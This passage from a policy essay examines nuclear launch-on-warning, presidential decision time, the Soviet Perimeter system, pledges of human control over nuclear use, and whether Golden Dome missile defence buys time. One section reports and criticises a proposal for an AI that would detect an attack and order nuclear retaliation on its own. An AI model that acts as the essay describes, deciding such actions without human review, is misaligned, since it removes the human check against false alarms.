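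Submarines in port would be lost too, but those at sea are very hard to find. The two typically on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads between them, and they can wait months for an order. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, concludes that launching under attack is unnecessary because the surviving forces could still deliver a devastating blow. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, defends the silo missiles against critics like Kimball, yet agrees that American forces "can always wait". The two sides mostly agree that the United States could retaliate after an attack, but disagree about whether it should also be able to retaliate sooner.

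Protecting the leadership is harder. A submarine missile could kill the President within minutes, and surviving submarines are no use if nobody with authority can reach them. The law sets out who takes over, and the military keeps an airborne command post ready to take off within minutes. Another type of aircraft can send the launch order and fire the silo missiles itself. Blair still considered the command system acutely vulnerable. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with this by giving some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, but the United States rolled that back at the end of the Cold War.

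### The case for keeping the option

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of how to give the President more time to decide. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, carried it out. Its report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), recommends keeping the ability to launch quickly.

Their main argument is that the possibility of an early launch helps deter Russia. A Russian planner who was sure of destroying 400 missiles on the ground might hope that the United States would then give in. If those missiles might be launched before the attack landed, the attack could achieve little and bring on a much larger war. Russia would also have to consider that a President with only minutes to think might order something extreme.

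The option also protects against an attack on the leadership, since a President who expects to die or lose contact with the forces can give the order first. But the same fear could push a President into launching on a false alarm. Chambers and colleagues therefore want command links that would survive an attack, to remove this pressure.

They rate a massive strike on American nuclear forces as the least likely of the situations they studied, and say that only Russia has enough weapons to consider one. Even Russia could not expect to destroy the submarines at sea. The option to retaliate before the missiles land therefore adds some deterrence to an already severe threat of retaliation. Nobody knows how much it adds, because that depends on what Russian leaders believe.

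The option deters Russia even if the President never uses it. A President could privately resolve to wait and still leave Russia uncertain. Chambers and colleagues reasonably object that a formal internal policy of this kind might leak, but a resolution that a President never writes down is much harder to leak.

### The case against it

The obvious danger is a false alarm. With the values used earlier, an early launch made sense only if the chance of a real attack was above 99.9%, and no warning system can provide that certainty. Chambers and colleagues reply that officers have recognised every false missile warning before the President had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They worry more that, in the middle of a war, a President will be right that an attack is under way but misjudge its size or purpose. Launch on warning makes that error worse too, because the President has to respond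 before seeing what the attack hit.

Critics also say that military procedure favours launching, whatever the written policy is. Gen. Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that the planners' procedures "powerfully biased" the President towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Blair calls this "jamming" the President and wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured it. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the scripts for calls with the President had become more conversational and that training put less emphasis on a massive attack. Both accounts may be accurate, since the President would still have the same few minutes to decide.

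Launch on warning may not save the missiles. An attacker could use nearby submarines to explode a warhead high above the silo fields every minute or so, endangering any missiles launched before the main attack arrived. This tactic, called pin-down, would be hard to coordinate, but an enemy trying to disarm the United States would already be attempting something much harder.

### Ways to give the President longer

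William Perry, a former Defense Secretary, and Tom Collina, a nuclear policy analyst, want to take the silo missiles off alert so that nobody can launch them within minutes. That would remove the deadline for ordering a launch. Perry co-chaired a commission that rejected the idea in 2009, and his change of mind suggests that the arguments on each side are close.

Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave Knight-Boyle two objections to taking missiles off alert. The first is that the missiles' guidance systems run continuously and often break or fail to restart after crews switch them off. The second is that both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. The guidance problem seems solvable in a new missile. The race is a serious worry if each side thinks its silo missiles are essential, but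 much less so if it trusts its submarines.

Blair would go further and scrap the silo missiles, so a president would never have to choose between launching them and risking their loss. But an enemy could then destroy every nuclear weapon on American soil by hitting a handful of bomber and submarine bases. Today it must also hit hundreds of silos, which Chambers and colleagues consider the fundamental reason to keep the silo missiles. Another solution, which the Obama administration considered, would be to put missiles on trucks, where they can hide. These would be expensive, and few American communities want nuclear missiles on their roads.

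In a crisis, the President could send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. Losing the silos would then matter less, so there would be less reason to rush the order to retaliate. But an enemy might mistake these moves for preparations to attack, and neither move would help in a surprise attack.

Some improvements wouldn't alter the forces. Chambers and colleagues think that better preparation would bring the most benefit for the least money. Senior advisers seldom rehearse a nuclear decision, and an adviser who has to ask what the options mean uses up the President's time. It is hard to get such busy people to attend rehearsals, and to keep any poor performance secret. Sturdier communications would ease the fear of losing contact, but they are expensive. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $154 billion for running and modernising the nuclear command system from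 2025 to 2034.

Proposals to make a second official approve a launch mostly aim to stop a President from starting a nuclear war without good reason, but a second approval would also delay retaliation. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security experts, would exempt launches made under enemy attack. This avoids the delay but removes the check when a false alarm is most dangerous.

### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

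The Soviet Union had a different way to deal with an attack on its leaders, a system called Perimeter that it put into service in 1985. In the West it is often called the Dead Hand. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications.

In his account, Perimeter did nothing until the leadership switched it on in a crisis. It then checked seismic, light and radiation sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and whether the General Staff was still in contact. If there had been explosions and the General Staff had gone silent, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces. The designers considered a version with no people in the bunker, but the Soviet Union did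 not adopt it.

So people still decided both whether to switch the system on and whether to launch the rockets. The first decision was much more meaningful, because officers who had lost contact with Moscow and whose instruments showed nuclear explosions would have had little reason to refuse to launch and no one to ask for guidance.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that somebody would retaliate if the attack was real. This is a good argument, because the system required explosions, and a false satellite report like the one in 1983 could not have met that condition. But Perimeter was secret, so it could not deter Americans who didn't know about it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

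In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed something similar in War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a President too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces, following decisions made in advance. Within weeks Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea. He strongly supported military AI, except in nuclear command.

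Unlike Perimeter, the proposed system would have to act on warnings rather than explosions, because it was meant to beat a short flight time. That would bring back the danger of false alarms and remove the person who might recognise one. Submarines had also largely solved the problem it was meant to address. A system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, could respond even in the case that best supports the proposal, an attack that kills the President and every successor before any of them can give an order.

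Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to take such risks. That describes a state with a few vulnerable missiles better than the United States. In 2019 they also judged that machine learning was too easy to fool to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has become far more capable since then, but nobody can test it on real nuclear attacks, because there have been none since 1945.

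They also see safer uses for automation, such as processing warning data faster. If software cut the first assessment from three minutes to one, the President in the submarine case would still make the decision, but would have seven and a half minutes instead of five and a half.

### Promises of human control

The 2022 American commitment keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decision. Britain and France made the same promise with the United States that year. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons requires human action. The statement is weaker than the ban in the Senate committee's 2026 draft.

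On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together, but they did not define human control or agree on how to check it. Russia appears to have made no matching pledge.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 100 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The vote did not withdraw the American pledge, but it suggests that Washington prefers to set its own terms. No treaty requires human control of nuclear weapons.

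These promises cover who must decide, but not how long that person should have or what they should know. A President who ordered a launch five minutes after a 30-second briefing would still have kept them all. The American wording about "informing" the decision may matter most, because it also covers the warning. But the defence official who confirmed the policy in February 2026 spoke of decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons, which leaves open how much of the warning may be left to software.

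### Can missile defence buy time?

Supporters of Golden Dome say that a fast defence would give leaders more time to decide. Guetlein (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in April that the shield would "expand decision space". Knight-Boyle reports the political scientist Peter Feaver's argument that if the defence shot down the incoming missiles, the President would not need to respond while they were in the air and could consult advisers before acting.

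If this worked, it would be a strong reason to let machines fire interceptors quickly. A mistaken interception would usually do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, so it could be worth giving up some human review of interceptions to allow more human review of nuclear launches.

Whether retaliation has to be ordered before the missiles land depends on the attack. North Korea could kill millions of Americans but could not destroy the American nuclear force, so the President would have time to decide how to retaliate even without a missile defence. A massive Russian attack would create time pressure, but it would also overwhelm any defence that the United States is likely to have soon. The present 44 interceptors, fired four at each warhead, would be enough for 11.

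The claim is most plausible between those extremes, for an attack on the leadership with a few missiles. According to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026), deterring such a strike is one of the two aims of the programme's first phase. But the defence would have to be very reliable. If four warheads were heading for Washington and it had an 80% chance of stopping each one, it would stop all four only 41% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 97% chance against each. A President who knew those odds might still feel pressed to order retaliation before impact.

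The result of an interception attempt may also come late. In the National Research Council's example of a 34-minute flight, the fourth interceptor reaches the warhead after 28 minutes. Launching the silo missiles takes about five minutes, so the President would learn the result about a minute before the last chance to launch them. The result of a boost-phase interception would be known much sooner, but Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors may never be built.

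A shield could also leave rivals with less time to decide. Suppose China has 100 long-range missiles and fears that an American first strike would destroy 90. A defence that can handle 11 warheads is nearly useless against 100 missiles, but it might stop most of the 10 that survived. China could therefore feel threatened by a limited defence that the United States may consider harmless, and respond by building more missiles or by planning to launch all 100 on warning.

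China seems to be moving this way. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military said again in December 2025 that China was shifting towards launch on warning. Analysts link the change partly to American missile defences, but also to accurate long-range conventional weapons. Chinese strategists disagree about its merits. China might have made the change without Golden Dome, which is only a plan so far. Knight-Boyle adds that Russia and China have both cited American defences as their reason for developing weapons such as hypersonic gliders, whose targets are harder to predict.

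Tom Karako, a missile defence analyst, told Lawfare that Golden Dome is "far more stabilizing than destabilizing", partly because stopping everything would be so hard. If he is right, Russia can be confident that many of its missiles would get through, but an American President couldn't rely on the defence to wait out a large Russian attack. Supporters can therefore hardly claim both that the defence is too weak to alarm Russia and that it is strong enough to give a President time during a Russian attack.

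American safety also depends on how much time the other side's leaders have to decide. Suppose the United States and China each have a 0.1% chance per year of launching by mistake, for a total of 0.2%. If a shield halved the American chance but doubled the Chinese one, the total would rise to 0.25%. Guetlein also says in his statement that Golden Dome's design "encumbers our near peers' decision-making capacity". He probably meant that it would make an attack harder for enemies to plan, which is a reasonable aim. But it would be dangerous if the design also made false alarms harder for them to resolve.

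Some measures could give both sides more time. Chambers and colleagues mention a long-standing proposal for the United States to help Russia improve its missile warning. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share data on missile launches, but they never opened it.
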